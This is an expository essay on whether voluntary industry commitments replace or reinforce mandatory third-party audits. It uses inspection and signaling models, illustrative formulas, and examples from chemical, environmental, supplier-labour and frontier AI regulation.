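# Whether voluntary industry commitments replace or reinforce mandatory third-party audit

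## Voluntary commitments, third-party audits and audit intensity

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm or an industry to meet a standard that no law yet requires. In a third-party audit, a body independent of a firm checks the firm's claims or practices against a standard. Chemical manufacturers, electricity suppliers and clothing brands have made voluntary commitments, and since 2023 developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made them about the severe harms their products might cause.

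Once a firm has made a voluntary commitment, regulators and legislators have to decide how much outside checking it still needs. They might check it less because it already seems to be taking care, check it just as often but look at different things, or treat the commitment as a reason to look harder. These responses differ in audit intensity, meaning how often, how deeply and with how much access outsiders check the firm. The dispute over whether commitments replace or reinforce mandatory audits is about which of these responses happens and which should.

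### Kinds of commitment

Economists who study pollution control classify voluntary commitments by how involved the government is. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) distinguished unilateral commitments, negotiated agreements and public voluntary schemes.

In a unilateral commitment, firms write both the targets and the rules for judging whether they have met them. Most such codes have no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. The best known, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, is a partial exception, and only in some countries. It began in Canada in 1984, after a series of major accidents made the industry worry about new legislation and local opposition. From 1993, teams of four assessed Canadian plants. Each team had two people from elsewhere in the industry and two outsiders,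 one of them from the local community. The trade association could expel a company that ignored the codes, though at the time of the survey it had never done so. French chemical firms adopted their version in 1990 without a recent accident or the threat of a law. They reported on themselves, and Börkey and Lévêque expected little effect on their pollution.

Negotiated agreements are contracts, binding or not, between an industry and a public authority. The industry accepts a target, and the authority usually agrees not to bring in a new law or tax unless the industry misses it. A European Commission inventory from 1996 listed about 300 of these agreements in the European Union, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. In a sample from seven countries, 90% of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2% of the German ones.

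In 1996, German industry federations promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005. The federal government announced that it would hold back two planned ordinances, one of which concerned energy audits, and an independent economic research institute monitored the targets. The agreement therefore replaced one outside check with another. Critics pointed out that German energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, whereas the agreement implied about 1.2% a year. Confirming the reported figures would therefore not have shown that the agreement had changed anything.

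In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran an early one, the 33/50 program, which asked firms to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, counted more than 50 voluntary programmes at the federal level. These are typically non-binding, and a firm that misses its goal risks little more than losing its membership. In Denmark's carbon dioxide scheme, by contrast, firms that joined paid a lower carbon tax, but first they had to pay independent consultants for an energy audit and commit to the profitable savings the consultants identified. A firm that failed to make these savings owed the full tax, including the amount it had already avoided.

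### Kinds of check

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria, a definition that appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*. It covers several activities that differ in who conducts them. Government inspection and the technical evaluation of AI models overlap with auditing but are not quite the same.

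| Check | Who carries it out | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The firm, or a consultant acting for it | The firm's practice with its own rules and objectives |
| Customer's audit | A buyer, or someone acting for the buyer | A supplier's practice with the contract |
| Third-party audit | A body independent of the firm and its customers | The firm's claims or practice with a standard |
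| Government inspection | Staff of a public agency | The firm's practice with the law |
| Model evaluation | The AI developer or outside testers | An AI model's abilities or safeguards with a test |

According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, an outside consultant can carry out an internal audit, because an audit is internal if the firm commissions it for its own purposes. ISO counts government agencies among third-party auditors. The narrower usage in the table, which keeps "inspection" for the state, is more helpful here because a regulator may well cut its own visits while requiring firms to buy private audits, and using one word for both would hide that change.

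In a mandatory third-party audit, the law requires a firm to hire an outside assessor to check its compliance. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister proposed wider use of this approach because agencies lack the resources to find violations themselves. American regulators already rely on it for imported food, children's products and medical devices, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The firm generally chooses and pays the assessor. The agency keeps its enforcement powers and takes on the job of supervising the assessors.

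In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. A model evaluation, such as a test of whether the model gives dangerous help with biology, is therefore not by itself an audit of the company, because it doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model.

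Assessments that involve outsiders can differ in how independent they are. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three reasons for involving outsiders. They may confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. In the last role, the outsider is closer to a consultant on an internal audit than to an auditor, but a company could truthfully describe any of the three as third-party assessment.

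### Who sets audit intensity, and what it consists of

A legislature can set audit intensity by requiring audits by law, but it usually leaves the details to a regulator. According to ACUS, an agency can set competence standards for auditors, require them to disclose conflicts of interest, make firms change auditor after a certain number of assessments, prescribe the tests, and require that results be sent directly to the agency. ACUS recommended more rigour and independence where a violation would do more damage. Auditors still choose samples and methods within these rules.

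Where no law applies, the developer decides most of an audit's terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers engage assessors at the times and depths the developers expect to be most informative.

Audit intensity has at least five components: frequency, scope, access, independence and consequences. Frequency is the simplest, though a yearly visit reveals less about software that changes every week than about a factory. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews backed by automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Scope is what the auditor examines. The Canadian chemical assessors, for instance, checked whether plants had put the codes of practice into effect but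 did not measure their emissions.

Access is what the auditor may see. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, notes that EPA inspectors had to conduct at least the first rounds of an inspection from outside the perimeter fence, so a firm could make itself harder to inspect by buying more land. An auditor of an AI developer might be limited to the public product, or might also examine the model's internal workings, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays and who can suppress the findings. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, lists consequences ranging from certificates and licences to citations and fines.

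The frequency and thoroughness of inspections can change independently. Heyes describes a model, from his own earlier work, in which firms can spend money on being hard to inspect, for example by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector who samples only part of it is less likely to find the dirty section. More thorough inspections make that spending less worthwhile and push firms towards more transparent plants. More frequent inspections have the opposite effect and can even increase pollution. So if a regulator visits volunteers less often, we can't conclude that it checks them less well without knowing whether the thoroughness of each visit also changed.

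### The basic inspection model

The usual starting point for thinking about enforcement is a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, which treats a fine like any other cost of doing business. Heyes sets out the version for pollution control. Complying costs the firm an amount *c*. If it does not comply, inspectors catch it with probability *a*, and it then pays a penalty *D*. A firm that cares only about expected cost complies if and only if

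*c* ≤ *a* × *D*

Suppose a filter costs $2 million and the penalty for running without one is $10 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the firm saves $1 million on average by doing without the filter. At 20%, the expected penalty equals the cost of the filter, and at that probability or higher the firm complies. The threshold is the cost of the filter, *c*, divided by the penalty, *D*. This threshold is a probability of detection, so if an inspection finds a missing filter only half the time, the probability of a visit has to be 40%.

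Compliance costs some firms more than others, so a given level of enforcement makes only some of them comply. If the penalty is $10 million and compliance costs are spread evenly between zero and $4 million, a 20% chance of detection secures compliance from half the firms, and a 30% chance from three quarters. Raising the penalty has the same effect as raising the chance of detection and is often cheaper, so very large fines combined with rare inspections look attractive in theory.

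In practice penalties are limited because statutes cap them, courts and voters consider harsh but rarely imposed penalties unfair, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes reports that some corporations have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets for this last reason. If the penalty is capped at $4 million, the firm in the example must face a 50% chance of detection before it will buy the filter, and if the cap is $1.5 million, it will not buy the filter even when detection is certain.

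Fines are often smaller than the gain from violating. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* examined civil violations of the US Clean Air Act by stationary polluters and found that in 36% of cases the firm profited even after paying its fine. If so, no increase in inspections at that level of fine would have deterred those firms. The EPA had authority to impose a larger penalty in every one of those cases.

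For a voluntary commitment, *D* is harder to determine because no statute sets a fine for breaking the commitment. The penalty is whatever the firm loses through expulsion from the scheme, damage to its reputation or the arrival of a stricter law, and for many schemes that may be close to nothing. Auditing the commitment raises *a* but does not change *D* unless somebody acts on the findings.

The simple model also assumes that inspectors visit firms at random, without knowing which ones have low compliance costs. Inspectors might learn something about those costs from whether a firm has made a voluntary commitment.

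### Frontier AI and the open question

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available, and frontier AI developers as the companies that build them. Many of these companies have published a frontier AI framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. It typically includes tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards that apply if a model passes some threshold. The first framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish one and four joined later. The frameworks began as unilateral promises, but California now requires the largest developers to have one, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. They also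 change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the developer Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They grade these audits by four levels of assurance and present them as a complement to regulation.

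A voluntary commitment may make an audit less necessary. If the firms that volunteer are mostly those for which taking care is easy, an inspector learns little by visiting them and could visit other firms instead. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration reasons roughly this way when it exempts members of its voluntary programme from routine inspections, provided they keep up comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. But auditors also need a standard to audit against, and where the law has not yet supplied a precise one, the firm's own published commitment may be the best text available. Toffel and Short (2008) observe in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that sincere self-policing and window-dressing are hard for a regulator to tell apart from outside the firm. A regulator who wants to inspect the sincere firms less must first identify them, which may itself take an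 audit.

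## What it means for commitments to replace or reinforce audits

Economists call two things substitutes when more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements when more of one raises it. People arguing about regulation use both words more loosely. Someone who says that voluntary commitments substitute for audits may mean that a careful firm needs less checking, that inspectors have stopped visiting firms that make promises, that firms do no more than an auditor will check, or that an industry made promises to keep an audit law from passing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while the others are false.

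| Question | If commitments and audits replace each other | If they reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does a commitment change the value of an audit? | An auditor finds less left to correct | An auditor gains a standard to check, or makes the firm keep its word |
| Does the regulator then audit less? | Volunteers get fewer or lighter audits | Volunteers get more or deeper audits |
| Does an audit duty make firms promise or do more? | Firms meet the legal minimum and drop the rest | Firms promise more, or keep more of what they promise |
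| Do promises stop an audit law from passing? | Legislators drop or weaken the bill | Legislators write the promises into the bill |

### How a commitment changes the value of an audit

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on how Japanese companies organise themselves, define activities as complements if doing more of one increases the return to doing more of another. They contrast this with the usual test in price theory, where two inputs are complements if a higher price for one reduces the use of the other. The price test concerns how much people use an input, while their definition concerns the value of using more. A regulator might stop using audits that are still worth a great deal, so the use of audits and their value need separate treatment.

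Two simple formulas show how a commitment can raise or lower the value of an audit. The formulas and their numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any industry. Let *v* be a firm's voluntary effort and *a* the audit intensity, each from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). *L* is the expected harm with no effort and no audit. Auditing costs *ka*²/2, so each equal increase in intensity costs more than the last.

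Suppose first that the effort is real and that auditors catch some of the harm it leaves. If a full audit prevents a share *q* of that remaining harm, the expected cost to society, leaving aside what the effort costs the firm, is

*L*(1 − *v*)(1 − *qa*) + *ka*²/2

A little more auditing saves *qL*(1 − *v*) and costs *ka*. The best audit intensity is where these are equal:

*a* = *qL*(1 − *v*)/*k*

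The best audit intensity falls as effort *v* rises, because auditors have less harm left to catch. With *L* and *k* both at 100 and *q* at 0.5, raising *v* from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the best audit intensity from 0.4 to 0.2.

Now suppose that the firm has promised effort *v* but will carry it out only as far as auditors make it. Let *b* measure how much harm a fully audited promise prevents. Expected cost is then

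*L*(1 − *bva*) + *ka*²/2

and the best audit intensity is

*a* = *bLv*/*k*

The best intensity rises with *v*, because a bigger promise gives auditors more to enforce. With *b* at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, raising *v* from 0.2 to 0.6 raises it from 0.1 to 0.3.

In calculus, the test is the sign of the payoff's mixed partial derivative, or how much the benefit of one more unit of auditing changes when effort goes up. If the payoff is minus the expected cost, this derivative is −*qL* in the first formula and +*bL* in the second. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the relation is symmetric, so each formula also gives the value of the firm's effort. In the first, another unit of effort prevents harm at a rate of 100 when nobody audits and 50 under a full audit. In the second, the rate is 50 under a full audit but zero when nobody audits, so the promise it describes is worth nothing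 without an audit.

Replacing audits can be a good outcome, because commitments make audits less necessary when they already achieve most of what audits would otherwise have to. When *v* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the regulator chooses the best intensity each time, expected cost falls from 72 to 38 in the first case, where commitments replace audits, but only from 99.5 to 95.5 in the second, where they reinforce them.

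Complements are also hard to evaluate separately. In the second formula, an audit of intensity 0.5 without a promise prevents nothing and costs 12.5, and a full promise without an audit also prevents nothing. Together they reduce the expected cost from 100 to 87.5. A government that tried pledges alone for a few years and then audits alone for a few years could reasonably conclude that neither works.

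Most commitments are probably a mixture of the two cases. Let *w* be the chance that the firm will make the promised effort without an audit. The best intensity is then

*a* = [*wqL*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *w*)*bLv*]/*k*

The best audit intensity falls as *v* rises if *w* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *q*), and rises with *v* if *w* is smaller. When *q* and *b* are equal, this threshold is one half, and if *w* is also exactly one half, the best intensity stays at 0.25 however much the firm promises. Two regulators could therefore agree about the harm, the cost of auditing and the skill of the auditors, and still disagree about whether a bigger promise calls for more auditing or less, because one trusts the firm and the other doesn't.

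### What regulators, firms and legislators do

A regulator may not choose the best audit intensity. It may have a fixed number of inspectors, be bound by a rule that exempts members of a voluntary programme, or want to reward firms for joining. It may also mistake a promise that needs enforcing for effort already made. A drop in inspections after a commitment therefore isn't evidence that audits have become less valuable, only that the regulator audits less.

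In the basic inspection model, firms make more effort when they are audited more. This can be true even where their effort lowers the value of further auditing. A regulator that withdraws its auditors because firms are making an effort may therefore remove their reason for making it. The symmetry that Milgrom and Roberts describe does not rule this out, because it applies to a single payoff, whereas the regulator minimises harm and the firm minimises its own costs.

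Some of the more direct evidence on whether auditing makes firms disclose more comes from accounting research. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010), in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements*, studied the earnings forecasts that managers publish voluntarily. Investors can't verify a forecast when it appears, but audited accounts later show what the firm earned, which gives managers a reason to forecast truthfully. Firms that spent more on auditing also issued more forecasts, and their forecasts were more specific and drew stronger share price reactions.

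These firms chose how much to spend on auditors, so the pattern might only mean that companies favoring openness choose both forecasts and thorough audits. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, which looks at clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that were forced to find new auditors. These clients issued forecasts more often after the switch. But a company whose auditor had just collapsed had other reasons to reassure investors. Both studies also compare better audits with worse ones, so neither tests what happens when a law first requires an audit.

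Ball and colleagues warn against extending their result to non-financial disclosures. An earnings forecast can be checked against actual earnings within months, but a promise to manage a rare disaster may never be tested in a comparable way, since a careless firm can go for years without an accident.

Mandatory audits could even lead firms to promise less. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check AI developers against their own stated policies, as well as against regulations and industry best practice. If an audit relied mainly on the firm's own policy, a cautious lawyer would advise making that policy vaguer, so that there was less to fail. The firm might still take more care, because auditors would hold it to whatever commitments remained. Mandatory audits could therefore reduce what firms promise while increasing what they do, and counting published commitments would measure only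 the change in promises.

Researchers can call two instruments complementary even when only one of them is ever used. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003), which builds on *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998), considers farmers whose runoff pollutes the same water. The regulator can measure pollution in the water but not each farm's contribution. It gives the farmers a period in which to meet a target voluntarily. If they miss it, the regulator pays to get information about each farm and imposes a permanent tax based on pollution in the water. The regulator hopes the farmers will meet the target so that it never imposes the tax.

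The farmers acted because the tax was available, so the absence of a tax does not show that the voluntary scheme replaced it. If the same reasoning applies to an audit law held in reserve, the absence of that law would not by itself show that firms' promises had blocked it. The important question is whether legislators could still pass it. If the promises make an audit law politically impossible, they also remove the threat that gave firms a reason to keep those promises.

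Firms do not always make voluntary commitments to influence legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* refers to models in which firms act early to prevent or weaken future regulation, but notes that voluntary agreements also appear where there is no strong regulatory threat. In those cases, perhaps nobody was proposing legislation.

### One firm and a whole industry

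Commitments can reduce audits of one firm without reducing audits across its industry. Under the first formula, suppose half the firms in an industry make an effort of 0.2 and half an effort of 0.6. If the regulator can't tell them apart, its best choice is to audit everyone at 0.3. If the more careful firms join a voluntary scheme and the others don't, the regulator can lower its intensity to 0.2 for the volunteers and raise it to 0.4 for the rest, keeping the average at 0.3.

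The average is still 0.3, and no firm has changed its behaviour. A researcher who followed only the volunteers would report that commitments replace audits, while one who counted audits across the industry would report no effect. Sending auditors where they are more useful lowers the expected cost per firm, but only slightly in this example, from 55.5 to 55.

Total auditing can also go up, because when inspectors skip the volunteers, it costs less to raise the inspection rate for the remaining firms. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, report this pattern in Mexico's Clean Industry programme, where certified plants skipped inspections for at least two years while inspection rates rose most in the kinds of industry where certification was common. They also point out that if the extra inspections make uncertified plants cleaner, comparing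 the two groups gives a biased estimate of certification's effect.

Under the second formula, a regulator that wants firms to keep their promises audits a firm that promises 0.6 three times as intensively as one that promises 0.2, so a firm that dislikes audits has a reason not to make promises. Under the first formula, auditors focus instead on firms with little to show, which gives firms a reason to volunteer commitments. Auditing commitments more closely could therefore improve each commitment but reduce their number, unless the law also required firms to make one.

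An industry average can hide differences between countries and between the issues a commitment covers. *Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) uses audits conducted from 2003 to 2009 at 276 factories supplying the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. The company's own employees audited the factories against one industry code, and an outside organisation verified some of the reports. Only seven factories met every requirement at their last audit. In central and eastern Europe, 88% of factories fully met the labour provisions, but only 20% met those on health and safety. In Latin America, the figures were 25% and 31%.

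Those percentages don't show how the code interacted with national law. To study that, the researchers compared two suppliers, one in Mexico and one in the Czech Republic. They found that private and public rules sometimes complemented and sometimes substituted for each other, depending on the country and on the issue, such as the use of agency workers or pollution. Two factories is a small sample, and the researchers did not interview line workers, for fear that employers would punish the workers. But if the relationship can vary between issues within one company's supply chain, a single answer is unlikely to be right for industry as a whole.

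### Rarer but deeper audits

The formulas treat audit intensity as one number, although it has several components. Suppose a regulator responds to a commitment by replacing four short visits a year with one long one. If each short visit has an independent 20% chance of finding a fault that lasts all year, the four together have a 59% chance of finding it. One long visit with a 60% chance does about as well. Measured by the number of visits, audit intensity has fallen by three quarters, but the chance of detecting the fault has hardly changed.

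Several short audit visits a year are not always equivalent to one long visit. If the short visits all cover the same equipment, they will keep missing the same faults, and the long visit is better. If a fault can appear at any time and do its damage within weeks, the long visit may come eleven months too late. Switching from one schedule to the other can therefore increase auditing for one kind of fault and reduce it for another.

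Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic reviews and automated monitoring for AI developers. This would deal with the problem by matching each check to how fast its subject changes, with deep reviews kept for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A developer could then have fewer full audits but more outside checking.

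### Promises to be audited

Some voluntary commitments are themselves promises of outside scrutiny. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. One of these commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), was to encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities by paying bounties for reports. Fulfilling such a promise adds outside checking, so it makes little sense to ask whether it replaces auditing in general. It is more useful to compare the checking a firm has promised with the checking a law would require.

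A firm can cancel checking that it arranged voluntarily, and that checking may be narrower than an audit, as a bounty for finding faults in a product is. The regulator therefore can't simply subtract voluntary checking from the amount of auditing it would otherwise require. If the two were equally good, and the best intensity of checking were 0.4 and the firm had already arranged 0.25, a law would need to add only 0.15.

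Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level where they could rule out significant deception. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice, recommends the next one as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. A promised audit at the lowest level would therefore leave much of the work of a higher-level audit undone.

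A weak voluntary audit may still make a stronger mandatory one easier to introduce. Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to try out the higher levels with auditors and governments so that the methods can mature. Those trials would make a later audit law more useful by training auditors to do the work. But they could also persuade legislators that the industry is already handling the problem and that no law is needed.

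## Commitments as signals of which firms are careful

An inspector who could tell careful firms from careless ones would spend most of her time at the careless ones. The usual case for auditing volunteers less is that voluntary commitments help her do this. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Careful firms are likelier than careless firms to make the commitment.
2. The regulator sees which firms have made it.
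3. The regulator therefore rates those firms as safer than the rest.
4. The regulator therefore audits them less.

Suppose that half of 100 firms are careful, and that 80% of the careful firms commit but only 40% of the careless ones do. The volunteers are then 40 careful firms and 20 careless ones, so a volunteer has a 67% chance of being careful, up from 50% before anyone committed. Of the 40 firms that didn't commit, only ten are careful, or 25%. In this example, the regulator learns more about a firm when it doesn't commit than when it does. If 80% of careless firms also committed, both chances would stay at 50% and the regulator would learn nothing from who committed, even if the careful firms were sincere.

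Regulators can usually see which firms have committed, because firms advertise it. But when a trade association signs for all its members, the regulator can't use the commitment to tell which members are careful. Firms may also be careful about one risk and careless about another. Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in central and eastern Europe, for example, did far better on labour provisions than on health and safety, so a regulator who inferred safe factories from good labour practices would usually have been wrong.

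Toffel and Short found that regulators used firms' voluntary reports of their own violations to identify firms that police themselves well, and moved enforcement resources away from those firms. Whether this makes sense depends mostly on whether careful firms are more likely to volunteer. To claim that they are, one has to explain why careless firms don't volunteer too.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

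Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot verify it. A costly signal is an action that reveals a firm's type because it costs one type more than another. The economist Michael Spence introduced this idea in a 1973 article on job markets.

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) considers a firm that knows how much a stricter pollution rule would cost it, while the government does not. If the firm would gain from the rule only when its costs are low, the government can believe the firm when it says they are low, because a high-cost firm would have no reason to say so. If the firm would gain from the rule whatever its costs, the government can't rely on its word, and the firm has to do something expensive to be believed. Firms that promise to be careful in return for fewer audits are usually in this second position,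 since careless firms would also like fewer audits.

Suppose that making and keeping a commitment costs 1 for a careful firm and 4 for a careless one, and that firms that commit get some relief from auditing. A firm commits if that relief is worth more to it than the commitment costs.

| Value of relief | Careful firm | Careless firm | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays out | Stays out | Nothing |
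| 2 | Commits and gains 1 | Stays out, because it would lose 2 | Which firms are careful |
| 5 | Commits and gains 4 | Commits and gains 1 | Nothing |

In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. When relief is worth 2, the two types behave differently, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If both types commit or both stay out, the equilibrium is pooling. Separation here requires relief worth more than 1 and less than 4, so a regulator can ruin the signal by offering too much relief. An agency that keeps adding benefits to attract members may end up unable to tell from membership which firms are careful.

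A regulator that understood this would not keep giving relief worth 5 to every firm that commits, but if it gave none, no firm would commit. In an intermediate outcome, called semi-separating, some careless firms imitate the careful ones and the regulator gives relief only some of the time. Suppose that half of all firms are careful and that the regulator is willing to give relief only if at least 75% of volunteers are. If every careful firm and a third of the careless ones commit, exactly 75% of volunteers are careful, and the regulator is indifferent between giving relief and refusing it. If it then gives relief to 80% of volunteers, the expected relief is worth 4, which is what commitment costs a careless firm, so careless firms are indifferent about committing. The commitment is still informative, but a quarter of the volunteers are careless.

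The example also assumes that relief is worth the same to both types, which is doubtful when the relief is from audits. An audit takes staff time at either type of firm, but a careless firm also faces whatever penalties the findings lead to. If the staff time is worth 0.5 and the expected penalties are 4.5, relief is worth 0.5 to the careful firm and 5 to the careless one. With commitment costs still at 1 and 4, only the careless firms commit, and a regulator who takes membership as a sign of care will mistake them for careful ones. Rewards that careful firms value at least as much as careless ones do, such as quicker permits or public recognition, don't have this problem.

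### Why the promise should cost a careless firm more

The separating equilibrium depends on a commitment costing a careful firm 1 and a careless firm 4. Announcing the commitment takes only a press release, which costs both firms about the same small amount. Keeping it costs the careless firm more because it would have to acquire the required equipment, trained staff and records, most of which a careful firm already has.

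A careless firm can make the same promise as a careful one and not keep it. If nobody checks, this costs the careless firm almost nothing, so the promise no longer shows which firms are careful. The careful firms are also at a competitive disadvantage, because only they pay to do what they promised.

Suppose a firm that breaks its promise is found out with probability *a*, and then loses 8 through fines, lost customers or expulsion from the scheme. A firm that makes a false promise therefore loses 8*a* on average. If relief is worth 2, the careless firm stays out only if 8*a* is more than 2, which requires a chance of discovery above 25%. The regulator can audit volunteers less than other firms, but if it cuts the chance of discovery below 25%, careless firms will join and the commitment will stop being evidence of care. This happens if the relief consists of not auditing volunteers at all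 and nobody else checks them, because *a* is then zero.

If the relief is more generous, say worth 5, the careless firm will join whatever the chance of discovery, because even keeping the promise costs only 4. Above a 50% chance of discovery, keeping the promise is cheaper than breaking it, so every firm commits and follows through. The regulator then can't tell from the commitment which firms were careful to begin with, but the commitment has made the careless ones behave carefully. A programme can therefore reduce harm without helping the regulator decide whom to audit, though it needs a fairly high rate of auditing to do so.

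Some actions can be credible signals without an audit because outsiders can see them. In Denicolò's model, the government directly observes whether a firm has adopted the cleaner technology, so the firm can't claim to have adopted it without paying for it. That assumption is reasonable for a new refinery process or a published product design, but less so for a promise about how managers will weigh safety against a deadline, which outsiders can't see. Someone has to check such promises, though staff, customers and courts may do some of the checking.

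### When a buyer can believe a supplier's own report

Large companies face a similar problem with their suppliers. Auditing every factory is expensive, so some companies ask suppliers to fill in a questionnaire about their own working conditions or environmental record. In *Sourcing from a Self-Reporting Supplier*, Lu and Tomlin (2022) ask whether a buyer can believe the answers when reporting is free and the buyer cannot verify the report.

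The model has one supplier and one buyer. Only the supplier knows its level of social responsibility, defined as the probability that it commits no violation. The buyer sells to consumers who react to publicised violations. The supplier reports its level, truthfully or not. The buyer then chooses how much to order and whether to conduct a more or less stringent audit.

In the model, suppliers can end up reporting truthfully when the buyer orders more from a supplier that reports a high level but also audits it more stringently, rather than rewarding the good report with a lighter audit. The good supplier accepts the strict audit to get the larger order, while the weaker supplier settles for the smaller order because it fears failing that audit.

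The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A large order is worth 10 to the supplier and a small order is worth 5. A supplier that fails its audit loses the order.

| Supplier | Expected gain from claiming to be good (large order, strict audit) | Expected gain from admitting to be weak (small order, lenient audit) | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% × 10 = 9 | 95% × 5 = 4.75 | Good |
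| Weak | 30% × 10 = 3 | 80% × 5 = 4 | Weak |
| Very poor | 15% × 10 = 1.5 | 20% × 5 = 1 | Good |

The good supplier and the weak supplier both tell the truth, even though lying carries no direct penalty. The weak supplier would lie if the buyer used the same audit for everyone, because it would get 8 from lying and 4 from honesty under the lenient audit, and 3 and 1.5 under the strict one. This fits Lu and Tomlin's conclusion that self-assessment is valuable only if the buyer has different levels of audit available and does not commit to one in advance.

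They also find that a buyer can benefit when audits become more expensive. One likely reason is that a buyer with cheap audits would be tempted to audit everyone strictly, including suppliers who admit to being weak. Those suppliers would expect this and stop admitting weakness. When strict audits are expensive, suppliers have more reason to believe that admitting weakness will bring only a lenient audit. On this reasoning, a government that subsidised audits to make self-reporting more honest could make it less honest.

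Very low-performing suppliers never report truthfully in the model. In the table, this is because the very poor supplier's faults are so obvious that even a lenient audit would probably catch them, so it may as well try for the large order. Lu and Tomlin recommend that buyers audit suppliers before approving them, to check that they meet a minimum standard, and rely on self-reports only from those that do. By the same logic, a regulator who wants to use voluntary reports to decide where to send inspectors would first need a round of inspections to remove the worst firms.

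The model therefore supports the claim that firms' own reports can reveal which of them are careful, but not that regulators should then audit those firms less. The reports are believable because a good report brings a stricter audit. If a regulator instead gave lighter audits to firms with good reports, with nothing else at stake, every firm would report that it was careful. The model covers one buyer and one supplier, and it assumes the supplier can't do much about its level of responsibility or what auditors see. In practice, suppliers sometimes hide violations from auditors, which makes weak suppliers less afraid of strict audits and their reports less believable.

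### What certified suppliers in China were like

SA8000 is a certificate for socially responsible employment. A factory applies voluntarily, and a certification body checks it against the standard. *Self-Regulation for Reputation-Sensitive Buyers* studied its adoption among large Chinese firms in the early 2000s. The researchers were interested in firms that adopt a standard to win business from buyers who worry about their own reputations, rather than to hold off regulators or activists. According to *Companies That Self-Regulate Benefit In Commercial Ways Too*, a blog report on the research, they matched records of 199 Chinese companies certified between 1998 and 2008 to government surveys to measure wages and export revenue.

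Before certification, the firms that went on to adopt SA8000 already paid higher wages than comparable firms that didn't. This suggests that the certificate separated better employers from worse ones to some extent, although critics had worried that bad employers could buy certificates from corrupt certification bodies in China. After certification, the adopters' employment and foreign sales grew, while the estimated effect on domestic sales was slightly negative and statistically insignificant. One would expect this pattern if foreign buyers were the audience for the signal. There was no evidence that certification raised wages further.

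A regulator could take this as support for treating certified firms as safer, at least on pay. But the wage gap may partly reflect preparation for the audit, since a firm planning to apply for certification might raise wages first in order to pass. According to the blog report, the researchers say that "firms work hard to pass the bar for certification" and then concentrate on exporting more. If so, working towards the certificate improved conditions, but an inspector should not expect further improvement after a firm receives it.

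In either case, the signal included an outside check. The study compares firms that passed an audit with firms that mostly had not sought one, so it can't show whether a promise alone to treat workers well would have identified the same firms. It also measures wages, which official surveys record, and a firm that pays well may still block its fire exits.

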